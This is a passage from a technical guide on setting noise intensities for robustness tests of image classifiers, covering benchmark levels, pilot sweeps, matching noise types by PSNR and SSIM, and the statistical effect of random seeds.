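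That turning point is a reasonable place to end a sweep if the classifier is meant to replace a person who glances at a picture. It is less suitable for a classifier that assists a pathologist, who can study a slide for minutes. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the three most robust of the 21 networks were more accurate than the participants, so stopping the sweep at the human limit would also miss a range in which networks still differ.

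Raising the noise intensity until accuracy falls to chance gives the whole curve and needs no human judgement. Chance is 10% for ten equally common classes and 0.1% for 1,000. When the classes are unequal, a network under heavy noise may give every image the same label, and its accuracy then equals that class's share of the test set.

In November 2026, Cohen and Gilmore made their own list of nine increasing noise levels because no released benchmark ran from clean images to pure noise on all their datasets. The first five levels are those of ImageNet-C. The other four have σ = 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.20 for Gaussian noise, and replaced fractions of 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 for impulse noise. They also blended each image x with uniform random noise u, using x′ = (1 − t)·x + t·u, where t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise) in steps of 0.1.

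Some noise types never bring accuracy down to chance. A bright digit on a black background, for example, keeps its outline under shot noise and speckle. The sweep for these types can end where accuracy stops falling.

### The benchmark's five levels

Taking over an existing ladder saves work and makes the results comparable with published ones. It also limits the tester's freedom to pick a flattering range. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a shared benchmark would prevent "moving goal posts" and selective reporting. They used several levels because the same corruption can be harmless or destructive depending on its severity, and they added up the errors over all five. These are the intensities in YAMLE's copy of their code:

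| Noise type and image size | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (σ), ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian (σ), CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Impulse (fraction), ImageNet | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Impulse (fraction), CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Speckle (σ), ImageNet | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
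| Speckle (σ), CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Speckle is one of four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for further experiments, so the usual ImageNet-C average doesn't include it.

At ImageNet size, each Gaussian σ is about one and a half times the one before, so the mean squared error slightly more than doubles at each step. The CIFAR-10 levels are much less evenly spaced. σ rises by half from level 1 to level 2, but by only 11 to 13% from level 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5, so the top three levels give nearly the same measurement.

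Small images get weaker noise because they have fewer pixels over which it can average out. An object that fills a quarter of the picture covers 12,544 pixels in a 224-by-224 image but only 256 in a 32-by-32 one. Shrinking the large image to the small size by averaging 7-by-7 blocks of pixels would divide σ by 7. This would reduce the strongest ImageNet noise from σ = 0.38 to about 0.05, which is between levels 1 and 2 for CIFAR-10. By this measure the CIFAR-10 noise is stronger, although the comparison ignores the fine detail the large image loses when it shrinks.

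The right range of intensities depends on the size of the image when the program adds the noise. Testers often enlarge CIFAR-10 images to 224 pixels to fit a large network. If they add the noise after enlarging, each original pixel becomes 49 pixels with independent noise, and averaging over those 49 reduces σ = 0.10 to about 0.014. The CIFAR-10 ladder would then be far too mild.

The same level number can also refer to different noise intensities in different papers. Cohen and Gilmore apply the ImageNet intensities to 28- and 32-pixel images, so their level 3 on CIFAR-10 has σ = 0.18, while level 3 in CIFAR-10-C, the benchmark's CIFAR-10 edition, has σ = 0.08. They note that CIFAR-10-C covers only the mild end of their range, because its strongest Gaussian noise falls between their levels 1 and 2.

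The choice of noise levels has a large effect on the scores. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged about 78% accuracy over the Gaussian, shot and impulse noise of CIFAR-10-C. A version trained for a quarter as long, with nearly the same accuracy on clean images, averaged 39% over the first five of their own noise levels. A report should therefore state σ or the replaced fraction next to the level number.

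### What five fixed levels leave out

Shen and colleagues examined how much of the possible range ImageNet-C covers. Because the same parameter value can affect two images very differently, they measured visible damage using visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the information a viewer could take from the original image survives in the damaged one. They subtracted VIF from 1 and called the result visual change, which runs from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (no information left).

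They divided this scale into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C has 250,000 images for each corruption, yet it covered only 0.436 of the scale for Gaussian noise and 0.385 for impulse noise. Weak noise was largely missing, with almost no Gaussian-noise images having a visual change below 0.5.

Adding the weak noise changed how models compared. Two networks trained with NoisyMix, a method that mixes training images and adds noise to them, had almost the same accuracy under ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the newer one was more accurate over the full scale. SIN was trained only on pictures repainted in the style of artworks, while SIN_IN_IN was also trained on ordinary photographs. SIN scored higher on ImageNet-C, but SIN_IN_IN scored higher over the full scale. This is probably because ordinary photographs help most with clean and lightly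 damaged images, which ImageNet-C mostly leaves out.

Shen and colleagues' ranking over the full scale gives every degree of visual change the same weight, and they point out that another weighting may suit a particular use. Someone who expects only heavy noise might still prefer SIN. The comparison covers only one trained network per method, but it shows that changing the range can change which network ranks first, even when the networks and noise type stay the same.

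Shen and colleagues score a network over the whole scale by computing its accuracy in each bin and then fitting a smooth curve that can only fall as the damage increases. They fix the start of the curve at the known accuracy on clean images. This lets them draw the curve through bins with too few images.

The curve is an estimate in the gaps between measurements, but the possible error is limited because the curve can't rise as noise increases. Suppose a network scores 95% on clean images and 90% at a visual change of 0.3, with no measurements in between. Its accuracy in the gap should lie between 90% and 95%, so the gap can shift the average over the whole scale by at most 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. If accuracy at 0.3 is only 60%, the possible error grows to 10.5 points, and the tester needs more measurements in the gap.

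Their own test sets had such gaps. They sampled the noise parameter uniformly at random and made 50,000 images per corruption. This covered 0.872 of the scale for Gaussian noise but only 0.641 for impulse noise and 0.590 for shot noise. They acknowledge that uniform sampling missed the weak end of the scale for these two types, because the noise grows so quickly with the parameter. Filling the gaps this way would take very many images.

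If a tester draws the replaced fraction for salt-and-pepper noise uniformly from 0 to 0.9, only 3.3% of the samples fall below 0.03, the benchmark's weakest level. If the tester spaces the values by equal ratios from 0.001 to 0.9, half of them fall below 0.03. Equal ratios are a good default for all three noise types. A series such as 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 covers weak and strong noise with few levels. Equal steps, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, miss the range where many classifiers start to fail.

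Shen and colleagues also suggest a way to cover the scale evenly:

1. Apply random intensities to some images and measure the visual change.
2. Fit a rising curve that links intensity to visual change.
3. Choose evenly spread visual changes and read the matching intensities off the curve.
4. Repeat with the new intensities until enough of the scale is covered.

They warn that this takes a lot of computing. For a sweep with eight or ten levels, one round on a few hundred images should be enough, and it doesn't require running the classifier.

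### A pilot run

Even well-spaced noise levels may not suit a particular classifier, because most of the drop in performance can fall between two neighbouring levels, as it did for the plant-disease classifier in *AgroVisNet*. A small pilot run before the full sweep shows where performance drops most steeply.

The pilot should use images from the validation set, which the final test doesn't include. It starts with widely spaced intensities, each twice the one before, and uses one noise draw per image. The tester then adds levels wherever accuracy falls too much in one step. This table uses invented numbers for a ten-class classifier tested with Gaussian noise on 500 images. Accuracy may not fall by more than 20 percentage points between neighbouring levels.

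| σ | Round | Accuracy | Drop from previous level | In the final sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | 94.0% | – | Yes, as the clean reference |
| 0.01 | First | 94.0% | 0.0 | No (ceiling) |
| 0.02 | First | 93.6% | 0.4 | Yes, marked as ceiling |
| 0.04 | First | 92.0% | 1.6 | Yes |
| 0.08 | First | 84.0% | 8.0 | Yes |
| 0.11 | Second | 71.4% | 12.6 | Yes |
| 0.16 | First | 55.0% | 16.4 | Yes |
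| 0.23 | Second | 37.2% | 17.8 | Yes |
| 0.32 | First | 22.0% | 15.2 | Yes |
| 0.64 | First | 11.4% | 10.6 | Yes, marked as floor |
| 1.28 | First | 10.2% | 1.2 | No (floor) |

In the first round, accuracy fell by 29 points between 0.08 and 0.16 and by 33 points between 0.16 and 0.32. The second round added one level in each gap, at 0.11 and 0.23. These are the geometric midpoints, found by multiplying the lower value of each gap by √2.

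A noise level is at the ceiling if accuracy stays close to its clean value (in this example, within 1 percentage point) and at the floor if accuracy is close to chance (here, within 2 points). Including one level of each kind confirms that the sweep covers the whole decline. Additional ones take more computing time and add almost no information.

Marking these levels also helps keep readers from mistaking equal scores for equal robustness. Two models that both score 94% at σ = 0.01 may differ greatly in robustness because noise at that level hardly tests them, and models that both score 11% may have failed at very different intensities.

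With 500 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rank similar models but good enough to find the steep part of the curve. The pilot takes 5,500 predictions, including those on the clean images. The final sweep, with eight noisy levels and 10,000 test images, takes 80,000 predictions with one noise draw per image at each level.

Neither benchmark's noise levels would have suited this classifier. The ImageNet levels start at σ = 0.08, where it has already lost 10 points of accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 levels stop at 0.10, where its accuracy would be about 76%, well before the steepest part of the decline. A tester who needs comparable scores can also run the benchmark's levels and report those results separately.

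When a sweep compares several models, all of them need to be tested at the same noise levels. The tester can run the pilot on every model and add a level wherever any model loses more than 20 points of accuracy between adjacent levels. The weakest noise should leave every model at its accuracy ceiling, and the strongest should bring every model to the floor. The tester can also choose the levels using a reference model outside the comparison, although a much more noise-resistant model might then never reach the floor.

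### Fixing the range before comparing models

A tester who has seen the results can often find a range in which a favoured model wins. Results from Cohen and Gilmore show how easily this could happen. Cohen and Gilmore compare networks with and without a rule, inspired by the Game of Life, that lets neighbouring units regulate each other. For a two-layer network on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the rule made almost no difference over noise levels 1 to 5 (an average gain of 0.1 points, 95% interval −0.8 to +1.0), but it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points over levels 1 to 9 (95% interval −1.9 to −0.5). On MNIST, the same type of network gained 5.2 points over the first five levels and 2.2 over all nine, which implies an average loss of about 1.5 points over levels 6 to 9.

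Cohen and Gilmore report both averages. If they had published only the results for the first five levels, the rule would have looked harmless on EMNIST and more useful on MNIST. They also tested their CIFAR-10 network on the official CIFAR-10-C images. The rule helped there under every noise type, and it also helped on average over their own noise levels. Because the two sets of intensities are so different, this gain is much less likely to depend on the choice of range.

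The spacing of intensities can change which model has the higher average accuracy, even when the weakest and strongest levels stay the same. Suppose model A scores 95, 90, 60 and 20% at four increasing intensities, and model B scores 88, 85, 70 and 40%. B has the higher average, 70.8% to 66.3%. Now suppose the tester adds three levels just above the weakest one, and A scores 95% and B 88% at each. A then leads by 78.6% to 78.1%, because the new levels give weak noise more weight in the average.

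The best way to keep the choice of noise levels from depending on which model does well is to fix the levels before running any of the compared models on the test images. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) sets its salt-and-pepper noise at 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.13 and 0.22 before testing any model, based on how much the noise changes 500 images from each dataset, as measured by PSNR and a second similarity measure.

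A pilot is riskier because it uses the classifiers' accuracy, but writing down a rule in advance reduces that risk. In the example above, the tester would record the starting intensities, the 20-point limit and the definitions of ceiling and floor before the first run, then use whatever intensities the rule produces. If the range turns out to be wrong during the final test, the tester can extend it for every model, publish the results for the original range as well, and state when and why they changed it.

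## Matching intensities across noise types

To find out which noise type hurts a classifier most, a tester has to apply comparable amounts of each. Equal parameter values don't give comparable amounts. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 shifts every pixel value a little, while salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.1 changes only a tenth of them, but usually by much more.

The usual scale for comparing noise types is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the noisy and clean pixel values. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels (dB). For pixel values from 0 to 1, it is −10·log₁₀(MSE), so an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30 dB. Stronger noise lowers the PSNR, by about 3 dB for each doubling of the MSE.

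### The squared error of each noise type

The rules for generating the noise give the expected MSE before clipping. E is the average over all pixel values x in the test images.

- **Gaussian:** each value changes by n, and the average of n² is σ². The MSE is σ².
- **Salt-and-pepper:** with probability p/2 a value drops to 0, a squared change of x². With probability p/2 it rises to 1, a squared change of (1 − x)². The MSE is p·E[x² + (1 − x)²]/2.
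- **Speckle:** each value changes by x·n. Because n is independent of x, the MSE is σ²·E[x²].

Only the Gaussian error is the same for every image. To calculate the salt-and-pepper and speckle errors, the tester needs the mean and standard deviation of the pixel values, because both errors depend on E[x²], which is the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation.

If the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.25, which is plausible for photographs, then E[x²] = 0.2025 + 0.0625 = 0.265 and E[(1 − x)²] = 1 − 0.9 + 0.265 = 0.365. The MSE is 0.315p for salt-and-pepper noise and 0.265σ² for speckle. A PSNR of 20 dB, which is an MSE of 0.01, requires σ = 0.10 for Gaussian noise, p = 0.01/0.315 = 0.032 for salt-and-pepper and σ = √(0.01/0.265) = 0.19 for speckle. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

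| PSNR before clipping | Gaussian σ | Salt-and-pepper p | Speckle σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 0.032 | 0.003 | 0.061 |
| 25 dB | 0.056 | 0.010 | 0.109 |
| 20 dB | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.194 |
| 15 dB | 0.178 | 0.100 | 0.345 |
| 10 dB | 0.316 | 0.317 | 0.614 |

At p = 0.1, salt-and-pepper noise has a PSNR of 15 dB, so its squared error is about three times that of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. Setting p and σ to the same value gives equal error only when that value is close to 0.315. When σ doubles, p has to quadruple for the errors to stay equal.

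With both parameters at 0.1, salt-and-pepper noise is 4 to 7 dB stronger than Gaussian noise on any image. The salt-and-pepper formula is equivalent to p·(0.25 + E[(x − 0.5)²]), which ranges from 0.25p for a flat mid-grey image to 0.5p for one that is purely black and white.

The effect of speckle depends on the image far more than that of salt-and-pepper noise. On the MNIST digits, where E[x²] is only 0.112, speckle needs σ = 0.30 to reach a PSNR of 20 dB. On the same digits in black on white, it needs only σ = 0.11. Salt-and-pepper noise needs p = 0.021 in both cases.

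The same speckle σ also produces different amounts of error on different images within one dataset. At σ = 0.194, speckle gives a PSNR of 26 dB on a dark photograph (mean 0.2, standard deviation 0.15) and 17 dB on a bright one (mean 0.7, standard deviation 0.2). Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 gives 20 dB on both. The tester could choose a separate speckle σ for each image to give them all the same error. This makes the comparison between noise types cleaner, but it no longer imitates a device with a fixed noise level.

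Cyranka, Georges and Meyer (2019), in *Mapper Based Classifier*, instead plotted accuracy against the measured distance between each noisy image and its clean version. This distance is the square root of the product of the MSE and the number of values in the image. For MNIST, with 784 values, 20 dB corresponds to a distance of 2.8, and their upper limit of about 5 corresponds to 15 dB. They note that one noise parameter produces a range of distances. For example, salt-and-pepper noise that replaces whole pixels at p = 0.03 replaces 31 pixels of a 32-by-32 image on average, but the number in a single draw commonly ranges from 20 to 42.

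Plotting by actual distance removes this scatter, but it can confound the effect of the noise with differences between the images. Under speckle, the points at large distances would come mostly from bright images, which may be easier or harder to classify than dark ones.

### The benchmark's levels in decibels

This table applies the three formulas, with the same assumed image, to the benchmark intensities in YAMLE's copy of the code.

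| Noise type and image size | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ImageNet | 21.9 | 18.4 | 14.9 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| Salt-and-pepper, ImageNet | 20.2 | 17.2 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Speckle, ImageNet | 22.2 | 19.7 | 14.9 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Gaussian, CIFAR-10 | 28.0 | 24.4 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| Salt-and-pepper, CIFAR-10 | 25.0 | 22.0 | 20.2 | 18.0 | 16.6 |
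| Speckle, CIFAR-10 | 30.2 | 25.8 | 24.2 | 21.7 | 19.7 |

At ImageNet size, the PSNRs of the three noise types stay within about 2.5 dB of one another. At level 5, Gaussian noise has nearly the same PSNR as salt-and-pepper noise because clipping removes much of the Gaussian error, even though Gaussian noise looks the strongest.

The CIFAR-10 levels are much less balanced. Salt-and-pepper noise is the strongest type at every level, by up to 5.2 dB. Its level 3 has about as much squared error as level 5 of the other two, so its levels 4 and 5 are stronger than any level of Gaussian or speckle noise. If a network does worst under salt-and-pepper noise at these levels, the larger squared error may be the reason.

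Equal PSNR also doesn't make results at the two image sizes comparable. The first version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reports that tests on 32-by-32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones. A matched set of intensities therefore applies only to the dataset and resolution it was matched on.

### Checking the formulas on real images

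*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* offers a good test of these formulas because it lists the measured PSNR of ten corruption types at five levels each. It examines three classifiers that base each prediction on a layer of named concepts. The researchers took Gaussian noise from the benchmark's own files. They also added six corruptions, including salt-and-pepper noise, for which they had no published levels to copy.

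They set those levels by measurement before running any model. They applied each corruption to 500 images per dataset, sampled across the classes, and compared the clean and corrupted versions using PSNR and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The damage had to grow with every level and stay close to a range based on the benchmark, from a PSNR of about 25 dB at level 1 to 12–14 dB and an SSIM of 0.30–0.40 at level 5.

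The table compares the measurements with the formulas, again assuming a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

| PSNR in dB | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, CIFAR-10: formula | 28.0 | 24.4 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| Gaussian, CIFAR-10: measured | 28.1 | 24.6 | 22.1 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| Salt-and-pepper: formula | 25.0 | 20.2 | 16.6 | 13.9 | 11.6 |
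| Salt-and-pepper, CIFAR-10: measured | 25.3 | 20.5 | 16.7 | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| Salt-and-pepper, ImageNet: measured | 24.9 | 20.1 | 16.4 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| Gaussian, ImageNet: formula | 21.9 | 18.4 | 14.9 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| Gaussian, ImageNet: measured | 24.5 | 21.4 | 18.4 | 15.8 | 13.4 |

The formulas are accurate to within about 0.3 dB for salt-and-pepper noise, and for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. The study doesn't include speckle, but its "random pixel dropout" allows an indirect check. If the dropped pixels turn black, the MSE is the dropped fraction times E[x²], the same average the speckle formula uses. The level 5 figures then imply an E[x²] of about 0.24 for ImageNet and 0.27 for CIFAR-10, close to the assumed 0.265.

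The Gaussian noise in the ImageNet files is milder than the formula predicts, by 2.6 dB at level 1 and 5.0 dB at level 5. Clipping and JPEG compression probably explain most of this gap. If brightness is spread evenly from black to white, clipping alone raises the predicted PSNR to 22.3 dB at level 1 and 10.6 dB at level 5. JPEG files usually store colour as averages over 2-by-2 blocks of pixels. For noise drawn separately in each channel, this averaging leaves ¼ + ¾ × (0.299² + 0.587² + 0.114²) = 0.585 of the squared error, which adds another 2.3 dB to the predicted PSNR.

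Together, the two effects predict 24.7, 21.3, 18.1, 15.4 and 13.0 dB, all within 0.4 dB of the measurements. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, and the study did not test it. It fits the close agreement on CIFAR-10, which comes as uncompressed arrays, because Ford and colleagues point out that saving images in this format adds no further noise. Different cropping of the clean and noisy images is an unlikely cause, because misalignment would lower the PSNR, not raise it.

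Noise from the files and noise applied in memory are therefore different test conditions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* counts them separately for Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise.

The noise types in the concept study still differed in intensity after calibration. At level 5 on CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise has a PSNR of 20.3 dB and salt-and-pepper noise has 11.7 dB, so the squared error is about seven times higher for salt-and-pepper. The researchers kept the benchmark's mild Gaussian levels and fitted their own corruptions to a much harsher range. They warn that levels can be compared within a corruption type, but that the same level does not mean equal difficulty across types.

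### Measuring instead of calculating

Clipping, resizing and file formats all change the error, so it is safer to use the formulas for a first guess and then measure the error. Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues (2020), in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, used a simple procedure that works with any measure of image difference. They added Gaussian noise at 40 values of σ between 0.01 and 0.60, averaged the measure over the dataset at each value, and found the σ whose average was closest to another corruption's score. To check the procedure, they applied it to the benchmark's Gaussian noise and recovered the known values of σ.

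For a noise sweep, the tester can do this in four steps:

1. Take a few hundred validation images at the classifier's input size.
2. Apply each noise type at closely spaced intensities, including clipping, rounding and any file format that the final test will use.
3. Average the squared error over all images at each intensity, and only then convert it to decibels.
4. For each noise type, read off the intensity that gives the target PSNR.

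The order in step 3 matters most for speckle because its error varies a lot between images. If one image has an MSE of 0.001 and another 0.019, their average MSE is 0.010, which is a PSNR of 20 dB. Averaging their separate PSNRs of 30 and 17.2 dB gives 23.6 dB, which makes the noise look less than half as strong.

On images with large black or white areas, it is essential to measure PSNR after clipping rather than calculate it from σ. Clipping removes half of the squared error of Gaussian noise on a black background, so on MNIST a σ of 0.1 gives a PSNR of nearly 23 dB instead of 20 dB.

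### SSIM and other perceptual measures

PSNR measures the size of pixel errors but not how they are arranged, so it can be misleading. At level 5, Gaussian noise in the JPEG files has roughly half the squared error of the same noise applied in memory, so the files have a higher PSNR and appear milder. But Ford and colleagues found the JPEG files significantly harder for models than the same corruptions applied in memory.

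PSNR can also agree poorly with human judgement. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared it with people's ranking of image compression methods and found a rank correlation of −0.14, where a good measure should give a value near 1. Those images had compression damage, not random noise, so the result is only a general warning.

SSIM compares the average brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows, then averages the scores over the windows. If the noise is independent of the image and leaves the average brightness unchanged, a window's score is about (2s² + c)/(2s² + σ² + c), where s is the standard deviation of the clean pixel values in the window, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and c = 0.0009 is a constant that keeps the ratio stable in flat areas. For σ = 0.1, a smooth patch of sky with s = 0.01 scores 0.10, while a patch of foliage with s = 0.2 scores 0.89. People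 also notice this noise much more in the sky than in the foliage.

Sparse noise scores as milder on SSIM than on PSNR. In the ImageNet measurements in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, the weakest Gaussian noise has an SSIM of 0.58 at a PSNR of 24.5 dB. Salt-and-pepper noise has nearly the same SSIM, 0.59, at 20.1 dB, with almost three times the squared error. One reason is that sparse noise leaves many SSIM windows unchanged. If 1% of the pixels change, about 61% of 7-by-7 windows contain no changed pixel and score a perfect 1.

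The matched intensity therefore depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10, interpolating between the study's measurements matches Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10 to salt-and-pepper noise with p ≈ 0.03 by PSNR and p ≈ 0.045 by SSIM. The average absolute change is 0.8σ for Gaussian noise and p/2 for salt-and-pepper, so matching by that measure gives p = 0.16. Salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.1 is therefore weaker than Gaussian noise with σ = 0.10 by average absolute change, but stronger by PSNR and SSIM.

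SSIM's main weakness is that it depends heavily on smooth backgrounds, which may matter little to a classifier. Newer measures have other weaknesses. LPIPS compares how a trained image classifier responds to the two pictures, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found it less sensitive to fog than other measures, perhaps because classifiers learn to ignore changes in lighting. Using LPIPS to match noise for a test of classifiers is also partly circular, because equal noise is then defined by a classifier's responses.

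### Matching by human accuracy

To test whether a network copes with noise as well as people do, it is natural to match noise types at the intensities where people make equally many mistakes. The best evidence for this match comes from Shen and colleagues, who plotted human accuracy for each corruption against visual change, their scale based on visual information fidelity (VIF). They put an 83% confidence interval around each curve. Where two of these intervals don't overlap, the curves differ significantly at roughly the usual 5% level.

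The curves for Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise overlapped. People lost accuracy at about the same rate under all four when the visual change was the same, so matching these types by VIF also approximately matches them by human accuracy. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the curves are identical, and the experiment didn't include speckle.

Most of the 21 networks came closer to human performance under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise. The two noise types gave similar results up to a visual change of about 0.8. Beyond that point, where people's ability to recognise the objects was falling quickly, networks did better under uniform noise. Intensities matched for human vision can therefore still differ in difficulty for networks.

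This weakens a common reason for testing only one noise type. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), a study of how well models that process images and text state their own uncertainty, uses only Gaussian noise because different noise types "have very similar effects". That seems true for people, but a tester can't assume it's true for a network.

Human tests are also slow. The full experiment needed 2,000 images with five participants each, or about five and a half hours per corruption. Shen and colleagues suggest a five-minute screening test in which people see pairs of noisy images and judge whether both have the same kind of noise. If they can't tell the noises apart, the tester can reuse the existing accuracy curve. Speckle might well fail this test because it leaves dark areas clean, but it could still affect human accuracy in the same way.

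### Matching by a reference model

A tester can also increase each type of noise until a reference network's accuracy falls to the same level, such as 50%. This directly measures how difficult the noise is for a classifier, but the matched intensities depend on the network used. If the reference network is also in the comparison, all noise types reduce its accuracy equally by construction. For any other network, the sweep can only show which noise types reduce its accuracy more than they reduce the reference network's.

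The benchmark applies a version of this idea after the test by dividing a model's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012. *VITA* lists AlexNet's average errors on ImageNet-C as 88.6% for Gaussian noise, 89.4% for shot noise and 92.3% for impulse noise. A model with 60% error on each noise type would score 67.7%, 67.1% and 65.0%.

This correction may be small only because AlexNet already misclassifies nearly every image at these intensities, so even a much harder noise type could hardly raise its error. A reference network's accuracy should be well above chance and well below its clean accuracy at the intensities used for matching.

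A match may not carry over to other networks either. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured how much accuracy CLIP lost under 19 corruptions and found that the drops were consistent across versions of the underlying network only for Gaussian and shot noise. Repeating the match on several reference networks with different designs would show how much it depends on which network is used.

### Re-reading a recent ranking

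In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) studied how noise disturbs the way a network groups images internally. They tested a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, and a ResNet-50, both fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. These are the two models' accuracies, with the PSNR that the formulas predict for each noise setting.

| Noise | Setting | PSNR | ViT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
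| None | – | – | 96.0% | 89.5% |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.1 | 20 dB | 91.5% | 63.0% |
| Salt-and-pepper | p = 0.10 | 15 dB | 62.0% | 10.0% |
| Speckle | σ not stated | unknown | 94.5% | 59.0% |

They conclude that salt-and-pepper noise is the most destructive type for the ViT and call its effect disproportionate, because it changes only 10% of the pixels. But it changes those pixels a lot. The salt-and-pepper and Gaussian settings are about 5 dB apart, so the salt-and-pepper images contain roughly three times the squared error. Gaussian noise would need a σ of about 0.18 to match that error.

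The test used 200 images, 20 from each class. The ViT classified 183 of them correctly under Gaussian noise but only 124 under salt-and-pepper noise. Sampling error can't explain this gap. The cause could be the kind of noise, the amount, or both.

The concept study suggests the opposite. At level 5 on ImageNet, its salt-and-pepper noise was stronger than its Gaussian noise by both PSNR (11.4 against 13.4 dB) and SSIM (0.14 against 0.17), but Gaussian noise lowered all three models' accuracy more than any other corruption did, to between 5% and 9%. This comparison is also confounded, because only the Gaussian images had gone through JPEG compression.

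The speckle result is even harder to interpret because Athreya and Rosen give the formula for speckle but no value for σ. They say the ViT is most robust to speckle. If they used σ = 0.1 again, the PSNR would be 25.8 dB and the squared error would be about one-twelfth that of the salt-and-pepper noise, so a small effect would not be surprising. The ResNet-50 did slightly worse under speckle than under Gaussian noise, which might suggest a larger σ, but the difference is only eight images out of 200 and could be chance.

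A fairer test would use all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and keep the Gaussian noise at σ = 0.10, with speckle at about 0.19. It would run salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.032, 0.045 and 0.16, which match the Gaussian noise by PSNR, SSIM and average absolute change, respectively. If salt-and-pepper noise still did more damage than Gaussian noise at p = 0.032, the ranking would hold under all three measures. If it did more damage only at p = 0.16, the ranking would depend on which measure the tester used to match the noise.

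## Random seeds: which runs to repeat and how many

Even with the noise type and intensity fixed, redrawing the noise changes the measured accuracy slightly, and retraining the network sometimes changes it a lot. A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, so repeating a run with different seeds shows how large these differences are. The tester has to choose the right step to repeat, because ten noise draws on a single trained network can make an accuracy look precise even if retraining would change it a lot.

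### Three sources of variation

- **The noise seed** fixes the noise draws. A different seed puts different grain on the same images, and some borderline predictions change.
- **The sample of test images** is a matter of chance as well. Another 10,000 photographs from the same source would include a few more or a few fewer difficult ones.
- **The training seed** fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. A different seed gives a different network, even if the method and the data stay the same.

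The random variation in a result about one trained model, such as "this classifier is 80% accurate at σ = 0.1", comes only from the images and the noise draws. A claim about a training method, such as "method A gives more robust networks than method B", also depends on the training seed, which is often the largest source of variation.

### Redrawing the noise

Let q be the probability, over all possible noise draws at one intensity, that the classifier gets a particular image right. If each draw scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance of the score is q(1−q). This is zero if the noise never affects the result and reaches its maximum, 0.25, if the classifier is right half the time.

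Accuracy is the average of N of these tosses, one per image. If the draws are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the sum by N² gives the variance of the average. The spread in accuracy from redrawing the noise is therefore

standard deviation = √(mean of q(1−q) / N).

Suppose a classifier always gets 70% of the images right, always gets 10% wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 20% right. Its average accuracy is 80%, and the mean of q(1−q) is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. With 10,000 images, the standard deviation is √(0.05/10,000), or 0.22 percentage points. With 200 images, it is 1.6 points.

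With R draws per image, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √R, so ten draws reduce it from 1.6 points to 0.5. Two draws per image are enough to estimate the mean of q(1−q). The estimate is half the share of images on which exactly one of the two predictions is correct. In the example, that share is about 10%, which gives 0.05.

If q is the probability that a model classifies an image correctly under a random noise draw, q(1−q) can't exceed 0.25. Redrawing the noise therefore gives accuracy a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 images, or 0.22 points on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. TensorFlow's version of ImageNet-C fixes the randomness, so everyone who generates it gets the same single draw for each image and severity level. With 50,000 images, a second draw would change the measured accuracy very little.

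### Sampling the images

To predict accuracy on new images, the tester also has to allow for the choice of test images. If p is the average accuracy, the accuracy measured with one noise draw on each of N randomly chosen images has a total variance of p(1−p)/N. The numerator, p(1−p), equals the variance of q between images plus the mean of q(1−q). In the example, these two parts are 0.11 and 0.05, which add up to 0.16, and extra noise draws reduce only the 0.05.

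| Test images | Draws per image | Standard deviation, same images | Standard deviation, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

The third column is for readers who only want to know how the model does on this particular set of images, and the last column is for those who want to know how it will do on other images of the same kind. With 200 images, even 100 draws leave an uncertainty of 2.4 points.

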